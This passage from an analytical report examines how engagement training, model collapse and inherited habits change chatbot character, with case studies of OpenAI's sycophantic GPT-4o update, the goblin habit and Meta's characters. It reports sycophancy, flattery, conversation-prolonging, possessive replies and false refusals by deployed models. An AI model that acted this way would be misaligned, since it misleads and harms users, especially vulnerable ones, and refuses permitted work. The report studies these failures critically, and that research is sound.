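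$$n=\frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

users. For a rise from 0.15% to 0.18%, that is roughly 290,000 per group, assuming the company can recognise every case without error.

OpenAI warns that even an accurate test for a rare condition may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of users with heightened attachment and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it would flag about 14 real cases and 100 false ones. The false flags would dilute a real increase in attachment so much that an experiment could need about 2.5 million users in each group to detect it.

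A company as large as OpenAI could run such a test, but few others could. The test would also have to run longer than the usual week, since attachment in the British trial built up over a month.

Smaller companies can test their heaviest users, who are most at risk. If 5% of these users showed heightened attachment, a company could detect a rise to 6% with about 8,000 users in each group. It should select them based on their use before the test starts, because the new model may change who becomes a heavy user. It can also compare average questionnaire scores, which is how the British trial found its effect with 2,028 people, though an average can hide a large change in a few people.

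Testing only the model's replies is easier than measuring users' attachment. OpenAI reported that an update cut undesirable replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%, and it has added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. The replies improved, but this result does not show how many users became less attached. The clinicians who graded replies on mental health topics also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

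### What return visits leave out

A larger test would not help a company whose only measure is return visits. Suppose a reply gives a user a probability $u$ of coming back because the chatbot is useful and, independently, a probability $a$ of coming back out of attachment. The probability of a return is

$$1-(1-u)(1-a).$$

A reply with usefulness $u=0.4$ and attachment $a=0$ brings back 40% of users. So does a reply with $u=0.2$ and $a=0.25$. A reward model trained on return visits should give both the same score, however many logs it learns from. If the second reply's attachment rises to $a=0.4$, it brings back 52% of users and should score higher than the more useful reply. To distinguish usefulness from attachment, the company needs a measure that responds differently to each.

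Surveys can supply one if they ask about both. In the British trial, ratings of helpfulness stayed level while sadness at the end of conversations rose. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes a questionnaire that asks whether losing access to the AI would cause emotional distress. The bookkeeper and the student would answer that question differently. The company should survey a random sample of users at fixed times, including people who have stopped using the product.

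A measure of attachment needs a carefully chosen cutoff. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, even participants classed as dependent typically disagreed that they feel anxious or upset when they cannot use a chatbot. They typically rated the statement 2 out of 4, while the other participants rated it 1. Counting only the people who agree would miss most dependent users, but comparing average scores between test groups would still include their answers.

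People may play down their feelings too. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) notes that users who grieve for an AI often expect judgment from others and hide their distress. Observing whether users choose to spend extra time with a chatbot can help check what they say. At the end of the British trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. They reported much more sadness than the rest, at 66 points compared with 36. But participants said goodbye to relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots at similar rates overall, so a goodbye is not a reliable measure of attachment by itself.

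Following people after they lose access is more informative. A company could recruit volunteers, randomly ask half of them to take a week off, and question everyone before, during and after the break. The bookkeeper would use another tool. The widower might feel lonelier, which would be evidence that his companion chatbot had been helping, and the student might sleep better. Distress alone is ambiguous, since people also get upset when they lose something useful, so the company should ask what they missed and what they did instead.

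Outages and retired models let researchers study how users react to a loss without running an experiment, but those reactions depend on the circumstances. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analysed posts in five Reddit communities and found that people experienced a loss differently depending on whether it seemed final and who or what they thought had caused it. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) therefore distinguishes what changed from why it changed when comparing such events across platforms. People who post about a loss are unlikely to be typical users. A company should not create a sudden loss just to study it, because some users' grief resembles bereavement.

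The last thing to measure is time with other people. The OpenAI and MIT trial used a short questionnaire about contact with family and friends, and a company could ask both groups in an A/B test the same questions at the start and again after a month or more. Chat logs are a poor substitute, because a user who stops mentioning her sister may have made up with her or given up on her.

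## Checking for model collapse and inherited habits

A company can study its users carefully and still miss a change that builds up over many versions of a model. Each version trains partly on text that earlier versions wrote. Suppose that after ten versions, half the characters in a companion app sound like Ilse. They flirt, promise a story tomorrow and say "I always answer". This could have happened in three ways, though many people would call it model collapse.

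Model collapse is the progressive loss of rare content and variety when models train on the output of earlier models. It happens by chance, because each model trains on only a limited sample of what the previous one could write. Narrowing is a loss of variety that happens because users or a reward model keep selecting one kind of reply over another. An inherited habit can spread without collapse or narrowing if an old model's overused phrase stays in the training text and the new model copies it. Identifying the cause matters because the remedies differ. Larger samples slow collapse, but they do not stop narrowing or remove a phrase already in the training text.

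### What copying loses

The best-known demonstration of model collapse is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the rare parts of the original data, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to that data and often varies much less.

The simplest case needs only a bell curve. Draw $n$ numbers from a normal distribution, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw $n$ numbers from that one, and repeat. The usual fit sets the variance $v$, a measure of spread, to the numbers' average squared distance from their own mean. Numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted curve is on average slightly too narrow:

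$$\mathbb{E}[v_{k+1}\mid v_k]=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)v_k.$$

With $n=100$, the expected variance after 100 rounds is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original. A few runs that keep much more variance pull up this average, and the median run keeps only about 13%.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the bias, and Shumailov and colleagues used this corrected estimate in their theorem. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show that the expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in any single run still shrinks towards zero. This happens because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance.

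Rare phrases disappear in much the same way. If a phrase is missing from one round's sample, a simple model that only counts phrases can never produce it again. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, a phrase that occurs once in the original data has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds. The chance rises to about 82% for a phrase that occurs ten times, and common phrases can last a very long time.

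Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then had it read each passage in the training set and write the next one. They trained the next model on this artificial dataset, which was the same size as the original. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

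Later generations wrote more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, along with some that it would never have produced. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that the error on real text rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The models got clearly worse but did not become useless.

The team generated text with beam search, which probably made the loss worse because it looks for the most likely continuation and so leaves out unusual ones from the start. Chatbots usually choose their replies more randomly.

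### How much fresh data it takes

In another version of the experiment, Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, and performance fell only slightly. The bell curve helps to explain why. If a tenth of each sample comes from the original source, and one ignores drift of the mean, the variance settles where

$$v=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)(0.9v+0.1).$$

For $n=100$ this gives 91% of the original variance, however many rounds follow. More generally, with $m$ fresh examples per round, the variance settles near $m/(m+1)$ of its original value. One fresh example per round preserves about half, ten preserve 91%, and a hundred preserve 99%. In this simple case, the number of fresh examples matters more than their share.

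Even a company with millions of new conversations may not have enough, because each rare kind of conversation needs its own fresh examples. A training set of 100,000 conversations might include only one with a user who has just lost a twin. Training on that set could preserve the overall variety of the model's replies almost perfectly and still cause the model to lose its ability to respond well to someone in that situation.

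### The dispute over collapse

Much of the early work assumed that researchers discard all the old data after each round of training. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) also tested keeping it. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After each round, the newest model generated as many stories as the original collection contained. The team replaced the previous data with these stories in one series and added them to all the earlier data in the other.

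Error rose when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. Accumulation also gives a model more text to learn from, so the team ran a control in which the dataset grew at the same rate but contained only artificial stories. Performance still got worse, but more slowly. Keeping the original stories therefore helped beyond making the dataset larger.

A simple statistical model shows why. Suppose the first round of fitting adds one unit of error. If each round replaces the data, every later round adds another unit, making ten after ten rounds. If the data accumulate, the $i$-th round's contribution shrinks as $1/i^2$, because it is diluted among all the others. The total can then never exceed

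$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64.$$

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this analysis to other statistical models. The share of original data falls towards zero as the collection grows, but the error remains bounded.

A model can lose some features of its training data even when its error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, the models trained on accumulated data still produced men and women but apparently stopped producing glasses and accessories. This is the early collapse that Shumailov and colleagues describe, although Gerstgrasser's team counted the result as a success.

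*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes, more pessimistically, that collapse generally persists when real and artificial data are mixed, unless the artificial share shrinks towards zero. It also finds that larger models can collapse more severely when the artificial data differ significantly from the real data, although this can reverse once a model is large enough.

The two positions are compatible because artificial data can do lasting damage without making errors grow without limit. Suppose someone estimates an average from data of which 10% come from a source that is always one unit too high. The estimate will be 0.1 too high on average however much data they collect, so its average squared error never falls below 0.01. If real data have a variance of one, 100 real examples alone would do as well as any amount of the mixed data.

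Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse, including rising error, loss of variety, loss of rare content and the appearance of invented content. In one chart, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, while another called it evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

They predict that future large models will lose some rare content but will not fail catastrophically, though they do not know how much will be lost or how fast. Several of them had also worked on accumulation, so they are not neutral, but their forecast is consistent with the face experiment. The forecast is about pre-training on web-scale text. Fine-tuning on chat logs uses far less data, and a company may rebuild the dataset for every version, which is closer to replacement than to accumulation.

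Researchers still disagree about how to define collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition, and *Context Collapse* (2026) repeats the list of eight definitions. Researchers agree more about the conditions for collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that collapse is inevitable when artificial data completely replace real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

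*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. In its analysis, a model collapses if it receives output, directly or through other models, from a model that has no stable source of data. A model can train entirely on artificial text without collapsing if the model that wrote the text has a stable source. TinyStories is one such source, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all its "original" stories.

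*ForTIFAI* (2025) instead modifies the training loss, which reduced collapse in tests on Llama 3 and Gemma 3. In its language experiments, each new model trains on a fresh portion of authentic text plus older portions that earlier models have repeatedly rewritten. A company that adds new material every month while its models rewrite the old is in a similar position, so new material alone may not protect what was in the older portions.

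### What this means for chat logs

Chat logs look safer to train on than a web full of machine-written text because a person wrote half of each conversation. Shumailov and colleagues predict that data from people's interactions with language models will become more valuable as the web fills with generated text.

But a model fine-tuned on a chatbot's replies doesn't learn to imitate the user's messages, so the human half of the log helps less than it seems to. The nurse's messages affect which situations appear in the training data and keep them varied, but they don't show the model a new way to answer. If an earlier version of the model wrote every reply in the training set, none of the text to imitate is fresh human writing, even though people wrote half of the log.

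The model also influences the nurse's messages. She mentions the tide because Ilse does, and she might not mention her sister again after an unhelpful reply. As a model's replies become less varied, the prompts that its successor trains on can become less varied too.

The most useful safeguard is a fixed set of good replies that are not derived from the company's own chatbots. It could contain replies by paid writers, licensed dialogue and rare conversations that staff have answered by hand. The company also needs permission to keep this set for years, so it can't include most users' chats if it has promised to delete them.

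Nie and colleagues have several such anchors at Meta, including the original Llama 3.1 model, its fine-tuning data and annotators' rewrites. Their larger 405-billion-parameter model would be a weaker anchor by itself because the team developed it through the same cycle, and a second model that learns from the same traffic can pass on the same losses.

### Narrowing by choice

Narrowing would happen even with unlimited data. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are flirtatious and the rest are plain. Users see random pairs of replies, and when a pair contains one of each, they choose the flirtatious one 60% of the time. The company trains the next model on the winners. If the flirtatious share is $p$, a winner is flirtatious either because both replies were, or because the pair was mixed and the flirtatious one won:

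$$p_{\text{new}}=p^2+0.6\cdot2p(1-p)=1.2p-0.2p^2.$$

The share rises from 10% to 11.8% in one round, which a company could easily miss. After ten rounds it is about 43%, and after twenty it is about 85%. It keeps rising towards 100% as plain replies disappear, even though the taste of users in this example hasn't changed and they would still choose the plain reply in 40% of mixed pairs.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating example is an image generator that shows a user four pictures. The user enlarges one, and the enlarged pictures end up in the next training set. In their model, people choose one of $K$ candidates, and a candidate's chance of being chosen grows exponentially with its score. If every new model learns perfectly from the chosen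 samples alone, the average score rises each round by an amount that depends on how much the scores vary, and eventually only the highest-scoring outputs remain.

With very many candidates, $t$ rounds of selection have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a penalty of $\beta=1/t$ for moving away from the first model. In the earlier example with Ilse's three replies, four such rounds would raise "I always answer" from 10% to 86%. A company could make this change with only supervised fine-tuning on popular replies, without choosing a value for $\beta$. With few candidates, the change is slower.

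Fresh data protect against narrowing less well than against collapse. Suppose 10% of replies in the original mix are flirtatious. If a tenth of each training set comes from that mix, the flirtatious share settles at about 55%. If half does, it settles at about 12%. A tenth preserved 91% of the bell curve's variance, but it is far too little here because selection raises the flirtatious share every time.

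*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the process in image models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The simulated users preferred airplanes, and the models produced more airplanes with each round. When the experimenters manipulated the users' choices, a limited amount of real data was not enough to counteract the manipulation.

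Selection also removes garbled sentences and pointless refusals, so a company would not want to eliminate it. The problem is greatest where people want different things but their conversations are too similar for the model to distinguish them. A model can learn to give plain replies to users who make clear that they prefer them, and to flirt with others. Without those cues, it learns to give everyone the style that most users prefer. A company can reduce this effect by setting a minimum share for each style in the training set, as Meta's team does for first turns, and by comparing retention among users with different tastes.

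### Signs of falling variety in deployed products

MiniMax stops training early because of a loss of variety it calls "entropy degradation", which could also hurt its business. In its companion apps, even niche characters have distinct groups of loyal users, who value a character's peculiarities. The company warns that a model that satisfies only the average user would make the characters more alike and drive these users away.

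MiniMax's test of role-play models includes checks for repeated phrasing, recycled plot developments and filler. Models play both the character and the user for 100 turns, which can reveal repetition that a single reply would not. MiniMax's model came first overall but fifth in the category that includes these checks. This suggests that variety is harder to achieve than the other qualities tested, but it doesn't show that preference training reduced variety, because MiniMax has not published scores from before and after that training.

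Meta's characters also became repetitive in places. Besides "OMG" and "mind blown", they overused stock refusals and "LOL", which appeared in 3.3% of replies. Some replies repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. The team reduced these loops by 57.8%, partly by penalising long replies during reinforcement learning. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%.

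A model can become more cheerful without becoming less varied, and Nie and colleagues do not report a general measure of variety. Their figures also can't distinguish the effects of selection from those of copying. They report that many unwanted changes disappeared within a few versions, once the team had noticed them and adjusted the data, which is evidence against a steady decline towards collapse, at least for the traits they measured.

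*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), the broadest study of variety in real use, examines users' messages in WildChat. The researchers suspected that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them with authority, and then learn them again from the people they have influenced. Both people and models would then wrongly treat their own repeated views as independent evidence.

Their mathematical model has one chatbot and $N-1$ users. The chatbot gives each user's belief a weight $\lambda_1$, and users give the chatbot's belief a weight $\lambda_2$, where a weight of one means trusting it as much as their own. The group settles on a false belief if

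$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1.$$

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. A chatbot with millions of users would almost inevitably cross it, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the chatbot learns from sources other than its users.

To test the idea, the team extracted about 5.4 million concepts from WildChat and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They counted messages as more varied if two random concepts from them were usually far apart on the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. The team looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of GPT.

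On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches with available data. Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, the variety of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after new versions, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. People may use a new version for a narrower range of things because it is better at some tasks, without any change in their beliefs. The study also does not show that the new versions had learned from these users' messages. Still, the drops are a reason for a company to track variety in its users' messages as well as in its chatbot's replies. If both fall, the users' messages, the "fresh" half of the log,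 are becoming less useful too.

No deployed chatbot is publicly known to have collapsed from training on its own logs. The accounts from Meta and MiniMax describe repetition and the risk of lost variety, not a model that became useless or could no longer handle most conversations. This is weak evidence that companies are safe from collapse, because they rarely publish measures of rare content and would probably withdraw a badly damaged model before many people noticed. A slow loss of unusual replies could continue unreported.

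### How a habit spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of an inherited habit, in which the company's models began to use more and more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't consider this alarming until the habit became much more obvious in GPT-5.4.

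OpenAI traced ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response, on average, as the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, a training reward meant to encourage this personality tended to score responses with creature words higher than responses to the same problem without them.

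The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of goblins and gremlins increased in Nerdy responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also found many of these words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, because it had reused responses that models wrote during training. A later model could therefore learn the habit from responses that an earlier model wrote after being rewarded for it.

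OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to instruct the model in Codex, its coding tool, to avoid mentioning them.

The reused text came from training runs, not users' chat logs, so this isn't a case of a chatbot learning from its public conversations. It is also unclear how much the reused text contributed to the spread. The reward could have changed GPT-5.5 directly, and a habit can spread from one personality to another within a single model. To measure the text's effect, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the creature words in its fine-tuning data and one without.

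The same thing can happen with chat logs if a company trains on its chatbot's old replies. Even if the company replaces the last reply in a conversation, the model can pick up habits from earlier turns in the prompt, as the emoji experiment at Meta suggested.

Mentions of goblins were easy to find once someone thought to search for the word. OpenAI's search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A keyword search wouldn't work for possessiveness, because replies such as "I always answer", "I was waiting for you" and "Did she even ask about your shift?" share almost no words. The company would need people or a classifier to judge whether a reply is possessive.

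Meta's team compares how often a feature appears in replies that annotators chose and rejected, in replies that did and didn't enter the fine-tuning set, and in the model's output after each stage of training. If a phrase is equally common in chosen and rejected replies but increases after supervised fine-tuning, the fine-tuning examples are a more likely cause than the annotators' preferences. Most of these features are stylistic, but a company could track possessiveness the same way.

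### Telling the causes apart

A company that finds its characters growing more alike can separate the likely causes with a few small training runs. The runs should all start from the same base model, use the same prompts and number of examples, and differ only in the replies, except where a test also removes a habit from the prompts.

| Train one model on | Train another on | What the difference measures |
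|---|---|---|
| Replies that people wrote | Random replies from the old model | The cost of copying a model |
| Random replies from the old model | Replies that users or a reward model chose | Narrowing by selection |
| Chosen replies | The same replies and prompts with the habit removed | How far the habit spreads through text |

The effect may be very small after one round, like the first 1.8-point rise in flirtatious replies. The company should therefore run several rounds, using each model to write the replies for the next one. A small model makes this practical, although a larger one may behave differently.

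An average score may barely change when a model loses rare content. If a rare kind of conversation makes up 1% of the total and the model's error on it doubles, the average error rises by only about 1%, assuming the error was the same for all conversations at the start. The company should keep a separate test set for each rare kind of conversation it cares about, and use the same sets for every version. It should also generate many replies to each prompt, since a model can write one good reply to a grieving user but fail to produce a different one when she asks for another answer.

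## Judging what engagement training did to the character of deployed models

A company can run such tests on its own models. Outsiders who want to know whether engagement training changed a chatbot have to rely on what the company publishes, what its staff tell reporters and what users complain about. These sources often show a change in a model's character, meaning the tone, values and manner it keeps across conversations, but they rarely show what caused it.

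### What would show that training was the cause

To show convincingly that engagement training changed a model's character, an investigator has to measure the same trait in the same way before and after a known change in training, such as a new reward. Complaints are a poor substitute because their number also rises when the product gains users or a newspaper writes about it. The investigator also has to rule out other changes from the same period, usually to the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model, which users normally don't see), the chatbot's memory of earlier chats, or the underlying pre-trained model.

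Suppose Ilse's share of possessive replies rises from 4% to 9% after an update that changed both the model's weights and her instructions. The company can run all four combinations on the same conversations, with no stored memories, and might get these invented results:

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 4% | 8% |
| New weights | 5% | 9% |

The new weights add one point and the new instructions add four. Someone who compared only the two releases could attribute all five points to training. The company would also have to train a second model without the engagement reward to find out whether that reward caused the one point.

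Pang and colleagues came close to this standard with BlenderBot 3, since their candidate replies came from one model and only the signal differed. But they tested the results on crowdworkers and never released those versions to the public. OpenAI's investigation into why its deployed models mentioned goblins also came close, although the reward involved was unrelated to engagement. None of the public cases below meets all three conditions.

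| Case | Trait measured before and after | Known change in training | Other causes ruled out | Training as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | No published score, but users noticed at once | Yes, including a thumbs-based reward | In part | Probable |
| ChatGPT, March 2025 | No | Users' choices between answers, dates unknown | No | Possible |
| Meta's characters | Yes, for some traits | Yes, many at once | No | Possible |
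| Grok's Ani | No | Few details | No, her instructions demand jealousy | Unproven |
| Replika | No | Users' votes, few details | No | Unproven |
| Character.AI | No | Not for the period of the complaints | No | Unproven |
| Talkie | No | New models, few details | No | Unproven |

### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023. Nick Turley, who runs the product, told The New York Times that this was controversial because staff were used to judging their work by how impressive a demo was. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. The default model was then GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year.

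According to OpenAI, its April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Say the primary reward prefers an honest reply to a flattering one by one point, while a reward for user approval prefers the flattering reply by two. If approval makes up a share $w$ of the total, the honest reply leads by

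$$(1-w)-2w=1-3w.$$

A change that raises $w$ from zero to 0.2 leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.4 points. A second change of the same size puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.2. An engineer who tested each change separately would have seen the honest reply score higher both times. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

The team ran A/B tests with some users on the handful of candidates that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the responses of one candidate, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

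Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off. It went too far in prolonging conversations, and it praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy, so the team had only its impressions to weigh against the numbers. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI launched the model because the people who had tried it liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

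The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. OpenAI also listed more serious behaviour, such as fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

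This is the best public evidence that training on users' reactions changed a deployed model's character. The behaviour appeared with the update, and OpenAI, which could inspect the training, named the new reward as a likely contributor. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and never published sycophancy scores for HH and its predecessor. The rollback removed every change at once, so it doesn't show how much the thumbs reward contributed. OpenAI also said the new system prompt mitigated much of the problem before the rollback, which suggests that instructions alone can make a model considerably more or less sycophantic.

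The thumbs reward trained the model on approval rather than engagement. As far as the two accounts show, engagement mattered when OpenAI chose which candidate to release, so dropping the thumbs reward might not have kept a model like HH from being chosen.

### Where OpenAI and The New York Times disagree

The two accounts differ most on whether anyone had identified sycophancy as a problem before launch. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged it, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss it.

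Both accounts could be true, since people can discuss a worry in a channel without recording it as a test result. If the testers missed the sycophancy, OpenAI needed a better test. But if they identified it and the company released the model anyway, a better test would have helped only if its result could outweigh favorable A/B test results.

The Times and OpenAI also describe the cause differently. The Times reports that the teams examining HH found a single cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI's longer account attributes the problem to several changes and adds that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was closer to the Times's version, saying the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". We can be fairly confident that user feedback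 contributed, but less confident about how much.

### The version OpenAI went back to

In its first statement, OpenAI said the restored version behaved in a more balanced way. Staff called this late-March version GG. It was less extreme than HH, but Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to the Times, OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

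Altman and other leaders had also received puzzling emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Those emails came before the April reward, so at least part of GPT-4o's character must have come from something else.

An earlier use of feedback may have shaped GPT-4o's character. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by To Vima, reports that researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. People involved in the training said staff credited the model with large jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

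Such choices could reward flattery, as thumbs-up ratings can. But no published measurement shows how sycophantic GPT-4o was before OpenAI used these choices, and the growth in users had other possible causes, including new features and publicity. GPT-4o's underlying model or the examples written for its fine-tuning could also have made it warm.

The harm attributed to GPT-4o is no better evidence of the cause. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. These cases are serious, but GPT-4o was the default model of the most popular chatbot until August 2025, so it would dominate such a list even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. A fair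 comparison would need the number of cases per user for each model.

A California judge has consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, breakdowns and a killing. Lawyers for the victims argue that the model favored engagement over safety. This is still an allegation, but the court can order OpenAI to hand over documents that could eventually show which rewards it used and when.

### GPT-5 and the protests over its coldness

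In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Many users found it cold, and some said they had lost a friend. One user quoted by Willison had relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* points out that the industry had mostly judged new models by test scores and paid little attention to the companions and working methods they replaced. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

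Outside experts compared the two models that October. Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems and giving advice suited to a particular condition, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab also found it much improved in simulated crises, except when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

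Unlike the April episode, these tests include a comparison of old and new behaviour by people outside the company. The results show that GPT-5's character was safer in these situations, but they don't establish whether weaker rewards for user approval made it safer, because GPT-5 was a new model with new training throughout.

OpenAI soon came under pressure to make the model warmer again. In mid-October, Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would let ChatGPT be friendlier. Users could choose a personality such as "candid" or "quirky". The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to employees who saw the message, he wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

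The protests themselves then affected the character of later models. In its retirement notice for GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that feedback from some paying users who preferred the old model's warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But this influence seems to have come at least partly through product decisions, such as adding controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and it came from the users who complained the loudest. A company that checks only its reward signals would miss it.

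### What happened to GPT-4o in 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said publicly that newer models had the qualities people missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that another reason was that OpenAI had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people would have liked to keep GPT-4o, because by then only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a sub-menu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1% may have been hundreds of thousands of people, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision.

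The petitions don't show that GPT-4o was unusually good at creating attachment. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that a Syracuse University researcher analyzed posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of them. The rest may have come from people who had lost a useful tool or disliked having no choice.

A later protest also makes GPT-4o look less exceptional. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that in November 2026 fans of GPT-5.6 mourned the model and called its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Some of the anger over GPT-4o was therefore probably an ordinary reaction to losing a familiar model. Researchers could estimate how much by asking regular users of each retired model the same questions and comparing how many reported distress.

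OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to software developers after removing it from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that GPT-5.1, one of the models meant to recover some of GPT-4o's warmth, left ChatGPT on 11 March. The campaign to save GPT-4o continued, and in October one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights without the training data or methods, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI planned to withdraw the oldest developer version, dated 13 May 2024, on 23 October.

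That withdrawal also affects anyone outside OpenAI who wants to measure how a year of updates changed GPT-4o, because the first version is the natural baseline. It differs from what ChatGPT users had, since ChatGPT adds its own instructions and memory, but that can help when studying the weights alone. Researchers can still make the comparison if they saved the first version's answers to a fixed set of prompts. Otherwise, they will have to rely on later versions.

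### Meta's characters from version 1 to version 15

Meta has published measurements of its characters' tone across many versions, which are lacking in the ChatGPT case. In their main text, Nie and colleagues report that positive tone rose to about 60% of replies, while preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. They also report that emoji use surged until they corrected it, and that false refusals, where a character declines a harmless request, fell sharply.

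The paper's detailed results support only part of this. The table gives percentages of replies for selected versions. A dash means the paper reports no figure.

| Version | Positive tone | Preachy tone | Contains an emoji | False refusals, internal prompts | False refusals, user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (March 2024) | 47.3 | – | 27.8 | 19.6 | – |
| 3 (April) | 47.4 | 26.9 | 24.7 | 18.9 | – |
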